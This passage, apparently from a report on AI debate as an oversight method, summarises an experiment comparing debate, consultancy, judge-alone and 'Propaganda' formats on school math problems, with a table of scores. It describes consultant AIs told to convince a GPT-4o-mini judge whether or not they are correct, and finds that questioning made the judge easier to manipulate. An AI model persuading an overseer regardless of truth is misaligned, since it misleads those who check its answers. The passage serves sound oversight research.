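Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their approach on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five advisors based on Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models. They used a squared-error version of the score, which has a maximum of 2. Besides debate and consultancy, they tested the judge alone and a format called Propaganda, in which an advisor makes one argument and the judge can't ask questions.

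| Format | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over ordinary consultancy is about 1.0 to 1.1, but its lead over Propaganda, a single unopposed argument, is less than 0.2. If Propaganda is the fairer baseline, most of debate's advantage disappears. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate.

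The instructions are another possible explanation. The researchers told consultants that it didn't matter whether their answers or arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. Advisors in the Propaganda format got the debaters' prompt instead, which said that an opponent would argue for the other answer. An advisor that expects an opponent may make fewer reckless claims, even if the opponent never appears. In preliminary tests by Elasky and colleagues, letting the judge ask questions did not significantly change accuracy.

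Scores tended to be higher with more persuasive advisors in debate and Propaganda, but not in consultancy with questions. These trends are rough because there were only five advisors, but they resemble the result from the trained consultants, whose growing skill helped the judge when they gave one speech but not when they gave two.
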